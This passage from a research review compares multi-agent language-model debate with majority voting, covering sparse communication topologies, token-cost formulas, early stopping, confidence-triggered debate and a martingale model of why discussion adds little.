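All-to-all debate has a density of 1. In a ring, each agent reads only its two neighbors, so a ring of K agents has K lines and a density of 2/(K − 1). That is 0.4 for six agents and 0.22 for ten.

The cost formula for all-to-all debate needs only one change, which is to multiply the reading term by D:

k = KT + (T − 1) × D × K(K − 1) × r.

In a ring, D × K(K − 1) equals 2K. With r = 0.5, three rounds of debate between ten agents therefore cost as much as 50 independent answers, compared with 120 if the debate is all-to-all. The gap widens as the group grows, because the cost of a ring rises only in proportion to the number of agents. For twenty agents, the figures are 100 and 440.

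In *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, Li, Du and colleagues (2024) tested whether fewer links do as well, using six copies of GPT-3.5 that each read five, four, three or two of the others.

| Peers read | Density | MATH accuracy | Input saved | GSM8K accuracy | Input saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 64.0% | – | 84.5% | – |
| 4 | 4/5 | 67.5% | 14.6% | 83.5% | 12.7% |
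| 3 | 3/5 | 63.0% | 29.2% | 86.5% | 29.1% |
| 2 (ring) | 2/5 | 66.0% | 41.5% | 84.5% | 43.6% |

The ring drops 60% of the messages but cuts the input by only about 40%, because each agent's prompt still includes the question and instructions. Accuracy was two points higher on MATH and the same on GSM8K.

Each score comes from about 100 questions, and the MATH questions were all linear equations in one unknown. Li and colleagues reduced the role of luck by generating the first-round answers once and reusing them at every density. Even so, accuracy shows no clear pattern as density changes. They also tried maths problems with pictures, and had agents judge which of two chatbot replies was more helpful or less harmful. Across all seven combinations of task and model, the ring never scored below all-to-all debate, but agents that read three peers scored below it in five of the seven. It is hard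 to see why reading three peers should be worse than reading either two, as in the ring, or five, as in all-to-all debate, so most of these differences are probably noise. The ring did about as well as all-to-all debate, and the evidence that it did better is weak.

### Groups and chosen links

*GroupDebate* splits the agents into small groups and keeps all-to-all discussion within each group. After a round or two of debate, a model summarises each group's results, and every agent reads the summaries before the next stage begins. At the end, all the agents vote on the final answer. With twelve agents in three groups, each agent reads three answers in an ordinary round instead of eleven.

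More groups mean fewer answers to read within each group but more summaries to read between stages. For K agents, T rounds, S stages and G groups, the reading grows roughly as K²T/G + KSG, which is smallest when G = √(KT/S). With that many groups, the reading grows with K to the power 1.5 instead of K². For eight agents debating for four rounds in two stages, the formula gives four groups. In a test of that size on MMLU, four pairs used 10% fewer tokens than two groups of four and were more accurate.

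Debate in groups used between 19% and 58% fewer tokens than all-to-all debate. With six agents and four rounds, grouped debate used 18,282 tokens per MMLU question, compared with 37,020 for all-to-all debate. Some of the reduction came from keeping less of the earlier discussion, since the grouped agents kept only the latest answers or summaries while the all-to-all agents kept every earlier summary.

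The accuracy gains are less convincing. Grouping raised the MMLU score from 64% with all-to-all debate to 80%, but that baseline looks weak, since Du and colleagues got about 64% from a single answer by the same model. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2025) later tested the grouping method on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Grouping scored 82.6% on MMLU, below the 86.8% for a single answer, but it beat a single answer on medical exam questions by 80.2% to 76.6%.

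Other methods choose the links. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CortexDebate*, had five different small models debate, and before each round scored how useful agent i would be to agent j:

W = C × R × I / S.

C estimates agent i's ability from its size and training data, R is its average confidence so far, and I measures how much its answers have differed from agent j's. S is larger for agents that have taken little part in the debate. Each agent then reads only the peers whose scores are at or above the average for that agent. This shortened the input by up to 70.8%.

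All-to-all debate scored an average of 60.5 over eight tests, a sparse graph without the scoring formula scored 62.7, and the full method scored 69.4. Most of the gain therefore came from the choice of peers. That makes sense when the models are unequal, because some agents' answers are more worth reading than others. Li and colleagues saw a smaller effect of the same kind when they put one GPT-3.5 agent among five weaker Mistral agents. The group scored 67.0% with the stronger agent linked to all the others and 65.8% with it linked to only one.

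AgentPrune, from Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Cut the Crap*, learns which links to keep. It gives every link an adjustable weight, runs the agents on a few questions, and raises the weights of links that were in use when the group did well. It then deletes the links with the lowest weights, and the agents use the remaining graph from then on. Added to two existing multi-agent systems, AgentPrune reduced input tokens by a reported 28.1% to 72.8%, while accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +2.8 points. (The token counts for the individual tests imply a wider range, from about 12% to 75%.)

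Zhang and colleagues developed AgentPrune, which learns which links to remove, after finding that randomly deleting 10% to 30% of the links among four GPT-3.5 agents raised accuracy on MMLU by up to 2.83%. This leaves open whether learning which links to remove helps more than removing them at random.

### Random peers and three rounds

In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that with eight copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on GSM8K, MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and two sets of school science questions. Each agent read the output of two peers per round for 14 rounds, and only the rule for picking the two peers varied.

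In the ring, an agent always read the same two neighbours. A second rule kept one neighbour and replaced the other with a new random peer each round, and a third drew two different peers at random every time. An adaptation of AgentPrune learned its links from separate questions. Another rule switched between the ring, the mixture and random peers according to how unsettled the group was, measured as

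U = H / (2 log K) + c/2.

H is the entropy of the agents' answers, which is 0 if they all agree and log K if they all differ. c is the share of agents that have just changed their answer. U therefore ranges from 0 to 1, and when it is high, peers are chosen at random.

Wang and colleagues also tried ending the random-peer debates early, either at round 3, after two exchanges, or once the majority answer had stayed the same for a while. A stricter version of the second rule also required U to be low.

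| How agents pick their two peers | When the debate stops | Average accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Round 14 | 76.3% | 57,250 |
| One neighbour, one random peer | Round 14 | 77.1% | 57,520 |
| Random peers | Round 14 | 76.9% | 57,380 |
| Switching according to U | Round 14 | 76.5% | 57,320 |
| Learned links | Round 14 | 76.3% | 57,590 |
| Random peers | Round 3 | 77.3% | 12,360 |
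| Random peers | Majority stable | 76.1% | 13,820 |
| Random peers | Majority stable and U low | 77.2% | 18,600 |

Choosing peers selectively made no consistent difference. Learned links did best on MMLU-Pro and switching did best on GSM8K, but neither advantage carried over to the other tests. Stopping at round 3 used 78% fewer tokens with no loss of average accuracy. Stopping rules based on agreement used more tokens than the fixed cut-off and were no more accurate. Accuracy was close to its peak anywhere from round 2 to round 5, so round 3 is not the only reasonable cut-off.

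The accuracy figures are too noisy to rank the methods. Most of the averages and spreads match three runs on 50 questions each (scores of 90%, 90% and 92% give exactly the published 90.67 ± 1.15), although Wang and colleagues report five runs. If the samples were that small, the most and least accurate methods in the table differ by only about three questions in 250. Three-round debates with random peers scored 43.3% on GPQA Diamond in one set of runs and 48.7% in another, with the same model and method. The token savings, however, varied little from run to run.

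The experiment also didn't include all-to-all debate. It shows that a simple sparse debate can match an elaborate one, but the evidence that sparse debate matches all-to-all debate still comes from older results, such as those of Li and colleagues.

The researchers then repeated the random-peer debates with three more OpenAI models, using GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and one of the science sets. They ran each debate to round 14 and scored it at rounds 3 and 14. The table shows averages across the three tests.

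| Model | Accuracy, round 14 | Accuracy, round 3 | Tokens, round 14 | Tokens, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.4% | 77.1% | 62,900 | 13,500 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84.9% | 85.1% | 62,300 | 14,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.0% | 82.2% | 40,600 | 11,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.3% | 82.0% | 33,500 | 7,700 |

GPT-4.1 is the exception. Stopping it at round 3 lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 91.3% on GSM8K and from 62.7% to 60.7% on GPQA Diamond. The GSM8K loss is unlikely to come from one lucky 14-round run, because the ring and the switching rule also scored about 97% after 14 rounds. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest of the four models, the group was less accurate at round 14 than at round 3 on all three tests. A fixed cut-off reliably saves tokens, but anyone who uses one should check how it affects accuracy with their own model and task.

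Smaller groups may also be enough. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), debates with more than two agents used far more tokens for similar accuracy. The method uses two agents based on different models and ends their debate when they agree or when they keep swapping answers, each adopting the one the other has just given up.

Careful link selection may still be useful when agents differ. Wang and colleagues used identical agents, so on average no peer was more worth reading than another. But *CortexDebate* used five unequal models, and Zhang and colleagues gave some agents malicious instructions. In the groups with malicious agents, pruning an all-to-all graph raised accuracy on MMLU from 78.4% to 83.9%. A rule that picks peers at random would have no way to avoid those agents.

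### Debating only when the first answer is uncertain

Even a short, sparse debate is wasted on a question that one agent would have got right alone. Fan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.0 Flash's single answers with the results of a three-agent debate on six tests, three of them about images. Depending on the test, debate corrected a wrong answer on 4.9% to 19.1% of questions and replaced a right one with a wrong one on 3.4% to 14.0%. On the rest, the extra tokens didn't improve accuracy because the answer was right both times or wrong both times.

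Their method, iMAD, tries to predict which questions will benefit from debate. One agent answers with its reasoning, then argues for a plausible alternative. It then picks a final answer and states its confidence in each answer. A program extracts 41 features from this text, such as hedging words, contrasts and readability, and passes them to a small neural network. The network gives a low score to answers that look wrong but correctable, and a score below 0.7 starts a debate. Fan and colleagues trained the network on two datasets that they did not use in the tests.

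On medical exam questions, iMAD matched the accuracy of debating every question (82.0% against 81.9%) with 1,300 tokens instead of 4,034. On GSM8K, it scored 84.8%, compared with 76.4% for debating every question and 71.3% for a single answer. It beat constant debate mostly by leaving right answers alone. Debate would have changed 14.0% of all GSM8K answers from right to wrong, and iMAD skipped the debate for most of these (11.3% of all answers). It also skipped debate on another 2.9% of answers that debate would have corrected, so its net gain over constant debate was 8.4 points.

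The GSM8K result needs some caution. A score of 71.3% is low for Gemini 2.0 Flash, possibly because the experimenters limited answers to 512 tokens, and weak first answers leave more errors for any method to fix. The reported average of 1,025 tokens also looks too low. iMAD started a debate on about 22% of the questions, so if those debates used the usual number of tokens, the average would be nearly 1,400. That is still well under half the 3,446 tokens for debating every question.

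Constant debate did slightly better only on MMLU, by 89.5% to 89.2%. On 3.5% of the questions, debate would have helped but the network skipped it, and it caught about as many where debate did help. Many MMLU questions ask for a short fact, and a model can state a wrong fact fluently, with no sign of uncertainty for the network to detect.

A simpler method is to start a debate when the model's own confidence falls below a threshold. Fan and colleagues tested a method called DOWN that does this. It used slightly fewer tokens than iMAD but was less accurate on every test, and scored only 72.6% on GSM8K. It did worse because wrong answers often came with high confidence, sometimes higher than right ones.

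Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, had more success with a different measure of confidence, the lowest probability that the model assigned to any token in its final answer. A leader answers alone, and the process ends there if that probability is high enough. Otherwise one peer challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader is still uncertain, a second peer offers support, and the leader may then consult an expert agent. Only the leader reads what others write, one peer at a time, so the amount of reading does not grow with the size of the group.

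On 500 problems from MATH, this method scored 87.2% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and used about 1,100 tokens per problem. A single answer scored 80.0% with 700 tokens, a vote among seven answers scored 86.4% with 5,200, and a three-agent debate scored 74.8% with 11,800. Yoa and colleagues also ran their procedure five times and took a vote, which scored 88.0% and used 5,400 tokens, slightly more than the seven-answer vote.

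The gains were much smaller with GPT-4.1-mini, from 73.0% for a single answer to 74.2%. Those scores are odd, since the same model got 79.8% on a set of only the hardest MATH problems. The prompts or the grading may have lowered its scores on the easier set.

The trigger can only help if less confident answers are wrong more often, which Yoa and colleagues checked on 2,000 answers. Accuracy was 85.5% when the least certain token had a probability of at least 0.99, and 50.9% when that probability was below 0.50. Confidence is therefore a useful signal, but about one in seven of the most confident answers was still wrong, and a debate that starts only on low confidence would skip them.

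### Why might reading less help?

Dropping messages saves tokens and seldom lowers accuracy, though the effect on accuracy is harder to explain. One proposed reason is that errors spread more slowly. In an all-to-all debate, a persuasive wrong answer reaches everyone in one exchange, while in a ring of eight agents it needs four to reach the opposite side. Right answers spread just as slowly, so this helps only when the agents would otherwise settle on a wrong answer.

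Li and colleagues tested part of this by showing a single agent between two and five solutions and varying how many were correct. Reading more solutions made the agent less likely to answer correctly when most of them were wrong, and more likely when most were right. This suggests that sparse debate should help the group on hard questions and hurt it on easy ones, which would fit the small overall differences. But the test used only three GSM8K questions, with 100 runs for each condition. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Shen and colleagues, which found that moderate sparsity limited the spread of errors while letting useful information through.

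Sparse groups may also keep a variety of answers for longer. Li and colleagues found that sparse groups took more rounds to reach a consensus, after which agents rarely changed their answers. They suggested that the longer discussion improved the result, but did not test this. Later results from Wang and colleagues count somewhat against the idea, because accuracy in their sparse debates was near its peak by round 2 and more discussion brought no consistent gain.

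Sun and colleagues favour a third explanation, that agents lose track of the useful material in a long input. Their sparse graph beat the full one by 2.2 points before they added the scoring formula. But removing links also changes which answers an agent sees, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. A better test would keep the same answers and change only how much text they take up. Du and colleagues came close to this when they tried summaries, which raised accuracy slightly, though on small samples.

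None of the three explanations has strong support yet. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain theoretically why sparse debate works and have no method for finding the best graph. So for now, anyone designing a debate has to find a suitable density by experiment.

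## Does debate beat a vote among independent answers?

Sparse links and early stopping reduce the compute that discussion takes. A vote among independent answers requires no discussion, and if it is as accurate for the same compute, there is no reason for agents to read one another's answers.

Much depends on the baseline. Five debating agents produce five answers before they discuss anything. An experimenter who compares their result with one answer from one agent therefore credits the discussion with whatever the four extra answers would have achieved without it. To separate the two effects, we can split the gain:

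debate − single answer = (vote − single answer) + (debate − vote).

The first bracket is the gain from extra answers, and the second is the effect of discussion. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured all three scores with five agents, seven tests and two small models. On average, a single answer scored 67.0%, debate 71.5% and a vote on the debaters' first answers 74.7%. The extra answers added 7.6 points and discussion then lost 3.1, leaving debate 4.5 points above a single answer. These differences were calculated before the scores were rounded.

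The dispute goes back to 2023, when Huang and colleagues found that a vote beat debate on GSM8K. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, compared several debate methods with self-consistency and found that debate did not reliably win, although some methods improved a lot with tuning. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) criticised comparing new debate methods only with one model's direct answer. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's count, debate systems beat the vote in 21% of the comparisons by Smit and colleagues and in 19% of those in *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*.

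### Voting on the debaters' first answers

Choi and colleagues took the vote among the answers that agents wrote before reading one another's, so it needed a fraction of the computation that the debate did. The table gives accuracy in per cent for that vote and for all-to-all debate after two exchanges, the best of the lengths they tried. The models are Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In HellaSwag, models choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and in HH-RLHF, models choose which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

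| Test | Qwen, debate | Qwen, vote | Llama, debate | Llama, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 76.0 | 99.0 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | 88.7 | 94.0 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| MMLU, medicine | 80.5 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| MMLU, formal logic | 55.6 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 80.3 | 80.3 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 85.7 | 83.0 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 49.7 | 48.7 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| Average | 73.8 | 76.9 | 69.3 | 72.4 |

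Sparse debate also trailed the vote, with averages of at most 73.3% for Qwen and 69.9% for Llama. Longer discussion made results worse. After five exchanges, all-to-all debate among Qwen agents averaged 70.5%, below the 72.1% for a single answer.

Oddly, the Qwen agents' majority was right on 99% of the sums in the arithmetic test before they talked and 76% afterwards, although Du and colleagues had found debate especially helpful on similar sums. That test accounts for debate's whole deficit with Qwen. Over the other six tests, debate averages 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. But with Llama, the vote still leads by 2.5 points when arithmetic is excluded.

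Debate led in six of the 14 combinations of model and test, but it used much more computation than the vote, which had only five answers. In the other eight, debate did no better than the vote. Most of the gaps are small, and the scores are consistent with test sets of only 100 to 300 questions, so a difference of a point or two means little. Choi and colleagues also tried a larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and voting again accounted for most of the gain. As a theoretical explanation, they proved that in a simplified model of debate, discussion doesn't change an agent's expected belief in the right answer.

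### Nine answers against nine calls

Ferreira and colleagues compared three-agent, three-round debates, which take nine model calls, with a vote among nine independent answers. Averaged over 23 small open models and four tests, a single answer scored 80.4%, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. The difference between debate and voting was statistically significant only on CommonsenseQA, where the vote scored 80.6% and debate 78.3%. Debate scored 0.9 points higher than the vote on arithmetic and 0.2 points higher on GSM8K. The debates used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, which makes voting the better choice when the two are about equally accurate.

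During discussion, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. Discussion therefore helped individual agents, but sampling more answers and taking a vote improved the group's answer at least as much.

Debate helped little with biographies, where Du and colleagues had reported a clear gain. Of the claims judges could check, 55.6% were right after debate, compared with 54.6% in a single biography. Nine independent biographies reached 64.6%, but Ferreira and colleagues pooled the claims from all nine before scoring them, which probably explains part of the lead.

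GPQA Diamond initially looked like an exception because a software setting limited some reasoning models to 4,096 tokens of thinking instead of 40,960. Under that limit, debate beat the vote by four points in a pilot with seven models and by 3.2 points with all 23, although the second lead was not significant. Agents working alone ran out of tokens in the middle of a derivation, while debaters could build on one another's answers and reach a conclusion sooner. With the full allowance, the vote scored 54.9%, debate 54.3% and a single answer 49.1%.

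Nguyen and colleagues found a much larger advantage for voting, but under tighter conditions. Their agents had to read and reason within one fixed window of tokens. Voting equalled or beat debate in 93% of 980 combinations of model, test, window and group size. Voting was significantly better in 57% of the combinations, and debate was significantly better in 0.5%. The gap depended heavily on the window size. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, it was 42 points at 1,200 tokens, where debaters had almost no room to reason, and less than one point at 6,000 tokens or more.

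*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) tested open models and found that debate beat the vote slightly on average, with many individual wins and losses that cancelled out.

### One agent that thinks for longer

A model can also use extra tokens to extend a single chain of thought. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with debate and other multi-agent methods at equal budgets of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The questions required finding several facts in sequence, such as a person's employer and then the city where that employer was founded. In the debates, two agents answered and criticised each other's answers, then a third call received everything they had written and decided the final answer.

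This way of matching compute budgets favors debate because it does not count the tokens that agents read. Even so, debate was ahead on average only at the smallest budget. The figures below are percentages averaged over four models and two tests.

| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 |
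| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 |

With a budget of 100 tokens, the models produced hardly any useful reasoning. From 1,000 tokens up, the gap shrank as the budget grew, probably because half of a large budget is still enough to reason through a question.

The strongest model in the comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was an exception. On MuSiQue, the harder of the two tests, debate beat the single agent by three to five points at every budget of 500 tokens or more. But the budgets were upper limits, and Tran and Kiela found that a single Gemini agent often stopped thinking well below them. When they told it to consider several interpretations of the question before answering, debate's lead fell to between zero and three points. Some of debate's advantage may therefore have come from getting the model to use more of its budget.

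Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical argument. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents derive from C. By a result called the data processing inequality, the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than their source does:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An ideal reader of C would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of M. But language models are not ideal readers. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, a model can improve by doing more work on the same information, and reading a peer's solution is one way to do more work. The inequality doesn't settle whether debate or a vote makes better use of a given number of tokens.

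The experiment also doesn't show whether debate beats a vote, because its baseline was a single chain of thought. In a similar result with small models, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that a single agent with ten times the usual output allowance was about as accurate as a debate and used a fraction of the compute.

### Tests in which discussion won

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, found the opposite. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and compared methods by estimated processing time, up to about 20 times that of a single answer. A single answer scored 64.3%. The best vote, among ten answers, scored 68.7%, and the best debate, with four agents and two rounds, scored 70.0%.

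A third method, mixture-of-agents, did better still, at 71.4%. It works in layers:

1. Several copies of a model, called proposers, each answer the question.
2. In the next layer, each proposer reads all the answers from the layer before and writes a new answer that combines them.
3. After one or more such layers, a single model called the aggregator reads the latest answers and writes the final one.

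The best setting had five proposers and four layers, so it made 3 × 5 + 1 = 16 calls. Unlike debaters, proposers have no answer of their own to defend, and nobody votes. They also read only the previous layer, whereas the debaters in this experiment could still see earlier rounds. The amount of text each proposer reads therefore does not grow with the number of layers. Even a small version with three proposers and two layers, which makes only four calls, scored 70.1%.

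The method works only if the proposers are good. When Wunderlich and colleagues replaced the proposers with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama and kept the large model as aggregator, accuracy fell to 52.9%, 11 points below what the large model scored when it answered alone. With large proposers and a small aggregator, accuracy was still 69.6%.

Debate's 1.3-point lead over the vote is weak evidence. Each score has a margin of error of about three points. Debate's 70.0% was also the best of several settings tried on the same questions, which tends to inflate the top score. The 2.7-point lead for mixture-of-agents has the same problems, but many of its settings gave better accuracy for their cost than voting did, and that pattern is harder to attribute to chance. Voting stopped improving at about ten answers, so a larger vote would probably not have closed the gap. Wunderlich and colleagues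 recommend voting for budgets below about three times the cost of a single answer.

In *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found cases where debate won. They had three different models debate for three rounds and added answers to the competing votes to bring their cost closer to the debate's. Debate beat the best vote 65.7% to 64.0% on the hardest MATH problems and 67.5% to 63.3% on GPQA Diamond, but lost 63.7% to 66.2% on MMLU-Pro. Each test had only 100 questions, and the best vote on GPQA Diamond cost about 9% less than the debate. When they trained a small network to choose which answers each agent should read, debate won on all three tests, though by only 0.2 points on MMLU-Pro. Mixing different models may matter more than the discussion itself.

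### Longer tasks with tools

Most of these experiments use exam questions. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied longer tasks in which agents search the web, analyse company finances, write software or plan moves in a game. They tested 260 combinations of task, model and team structure, giving single agents and teams the same prompts, tools and computing budget.

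The results varied by task. A team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could divide the work. On game planning, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower. These are changes relative to the single agent's score, so a rise from 40% to 50% would count as 25%. Teams whose members communicated directly with one another, the structure closest to multi-agent debate, gained 9.2% on web browsing.

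Extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task. The statistical model behind that threshold explains only 37% of the variation in results, so the threshold is a rough guide. The study also provides little evidence about whether to debate a single question, because much of a team's advantage came from dividing up work. It does suggest that more capable models benefit less from teamwork.

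### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared nine studies, including six of those described above. Five of them tested multi-agent systems against both a single answer and a stronger baseline combining several independent answers. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123 of these paired comparisons, but in 53 of them (43%) its lead disappeared against the stronger baseline. Only 15 of those 53 leads over the single answer were clearly larger than chance would produce, so many were doubtful to begin with.

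The table shows the average difference in each of the six studies, in percentage points. A negative number means the multi-agent systems did worse.

| Study | What the comparison held equal | Against a single answer | Against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smit and colleagues | Not reported | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* | No resource, or not reported | −5.8 | −7.3 |
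| Choi and colleagues | Number of agents | +4.5 | −3.1 |
| Tran and Kiela | Thinking tokens | – | −0.7 |
| Kim and colleagues | Number of steps | – | −4.2 |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Processing time, roughly | – | +2.0 |

The other three studies had averages of −2.1, −4.1 and −7.0. Excluding Wunderlich and colleagues, who used a different method of comparison, the average over all 474 comparisons was −4.2 points. The multi-agent system was clearly ahead in 35 of them and clearly behind in 171.

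The −4.2 is not a reliable estimate of the typical effect of discussion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did not search the literature systematically, and six of the nine papers are sceptical audits, which are likely to contain bad results for multi-agent systems. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* supplies a large share of the comparisons, and without it the average is −2.9. The nine papers also cover many systems other than debate. In Tran and Kiela's study, for example, half the comparisons test a relay in which each agent continues the previous one's work, and without the relay that study's average changes from −0.7 to +0.2. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit uses results from the studies already described, so it adds no independent evidence. It mainly shows how often a lead depends on a weak baseline.

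### Debate and voting at equal tokens

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new experiment comparing debate with voting at equal total tokens, including those that agents read. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated each of 250 MMLU-Pro questions for three rounds. The same model also answered each question 16 times independently, which gave the accuracy of votes among 1 to 16 answers. A curve through those results estimated a vote's accuracy at a given number of tokens.

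Debate scored 56.7% and the vote 58.1%. The difference, computed from unrounded scores, was −1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to +3.5. Debate used more tokens than all 16 answers together, which gave it an advantage in the comparison. With 24 answers, which together used at least as many tokens as the debate, the difference was −2.6 points. The experiment therefore makes a large advantage for debate unlikely in this setting, but it does not show whether debate is slightly better or slightly worse than the vote.

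A vote on the five debaters' first answers scored only 0.8 points less than the full debate and used 78% fewer tokens. Anyone who runs a debate already has these answers, so they can make the same comparison without running the models again.

In another version, the agents read solutions to unrelated questions instead of one another's work. They scored 55.0%, only 1.7 points below the real debate. If that difference is typical, most of any gain after round 1 came from attempting the question again, not from reading what their peers had written.

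Mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below the vote here, with an interval from −11.8 to −2.8. The result for Llama 3.1 70B on the same test was very different, possibly because a small model is worse at telling which of the answers it is given is right. But the experiment used only one small model, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns that the results may not hold for the strongest models.

### Why do the studies disagree?

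Wunderlich and colleagues found that debate beat voting by 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro, while Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that it lost by 1.5, but the second experiment's interval easily includes the first result. Both results are consistent with a true difference near zero. Most experiments with 100 to 300 questions are too small to show whether such a difference favors debate or voting.

The choice of budget explains some of the remaining spread in results. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the contrast between their results and those of Wunderlich and colleagues to the context window. Their agents lost room for reasoning with every answer they read, whereas Wunderlich's agents each had a full window. Measuring the budget in processing time also favours debate more than counting tokens does, because models read faster than they write. But Tran and Kiela did not count reading toward the budget,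 and debate still didn't win on average, so the choice of budget cannot explain all of the spread.

No kind of question consistently favours debate across these studies. Debate did worst on mathematics in Choi and colleagues' tests, but it beat the vote on mathematics in Ye and colleagues' tests. On CommonsenseQA, debate beat the vote with Choi's Qwen agents but lost to it with the Llama agents.

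Tuning probably matters more. A vote has little to adjust apart from the number of answers, but a debate also has the number of rounds, which agents see each other's answers, and a prompt that affects how readily agents give way. Smit and colleagues found that changing how much agents agreed with one another could make a debate method outperform every non-debate method they tested. A comparison may therefore underrate debate if it uses the default settings, and will overrate it if it reports only the best of many settings. A fair test would tune both methods on one set of questions and compare them on another.

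In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) blame debate's poor results on the usual protocols. They say that agents seeking consensus drop useful disagreements too early, while agents competing to win mislead one another. They report better results when agents share the goal of giving truthful and informative messages. If they are right, the experiments above show that common debate protocols are weak but don't test better ones.

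### What about the strongest models?

No published test on the strongest models of 2026 appears to compare debate with a vote that uses the same amount of compute. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. Tran and Kiela's debates with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, come closest, but they were compared with a single chain of thought rather than a vote.

The available results conflict on whether more capable models gain more from working together. Debate did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue than with any of the weaker models, which might mean that capable models make better use of criticism. But Kim and colleagues found that teams helped less as single agents improved. Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with the relay across several generations of Gemini, and the relay never consistently did better.

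Exam questions that the strongest models nearly always get right cannot show whether debate beats a vote, which is partly why Ferreira and colleagues chose small models. A useful test of the newest models would need problems they still often get wrong, and enough of them to detect a difference of one or two points.

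## Why does discussion often add so little?

A vote is hard to beat because it helps even when the right answer is only slightly more likely than each wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question 40% of the time and each of the three wrong answers 20% of the time. If five independent runs vote and a coin toss settles ties, the right answer wins 51% of the time. Its chances approach 100% as the number of voters grows.

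### How a small lead grows

Choi and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let the right answer be the most likely of m options, with a lead of Δ over the next most likely (0.2 in the example). If there are K independent voters and K is greater than m/Δ², the vote is right with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−K(Δ/√m − 1/√K)²).

This guarantee is loose. In the example, it applies only to groups of more than 100 voters, and its lower bound for 400 voters is only 63%. Another bound, from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, is 1 − (m − 1)exp(−KΔ²/2), which gives 94.5% for 200 voters. Both bounds approach 1 as K grows, however small the lead.

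Separate runs of one model on one question are independent, but copies of a model are likely to get the same questions wrong. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi drew 16 answers per MMLU-Pro question from Llama 3.1 8B and found an average correlation of 0.49 between the correctness of any two answers. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, those 16 answers carry about as much information as two independent ones. Voting removes scattered mistakes but cannot help on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong. Discussion can beat voting only if it corrects more of those questions than it spoils among the others.

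### Debate as counting

Choi and colleagues use a simple model of debate to explain why discussion often adds so little. Each agent assigns a weight to every possible answer, and its probability of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

For example, three identical agents might each put a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one. Each agent's belief in the right answer is that answer's share of the weight, which is 3/5, or 60%. Each agent answers, then reads all three answers.

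| Right answers among the three | Probability | New weights (right, wrong) | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3, 5 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4, 4 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5, 3 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6, 2 | 75.0% |

The agents' belief changes in all four cases, but its probability-weighted average is still 60%. Mathematicians call this kind of process a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is the standard example.

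By the theorem, an agent's belief is a martingale if it equals the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. To prove this, let A be the agent's total weight, p its belief and n the number of answers it reads. The expected number of right answers among them is np, so the agent's expected new belief is (Ap + np)/(A + n), which equals its current belief p.

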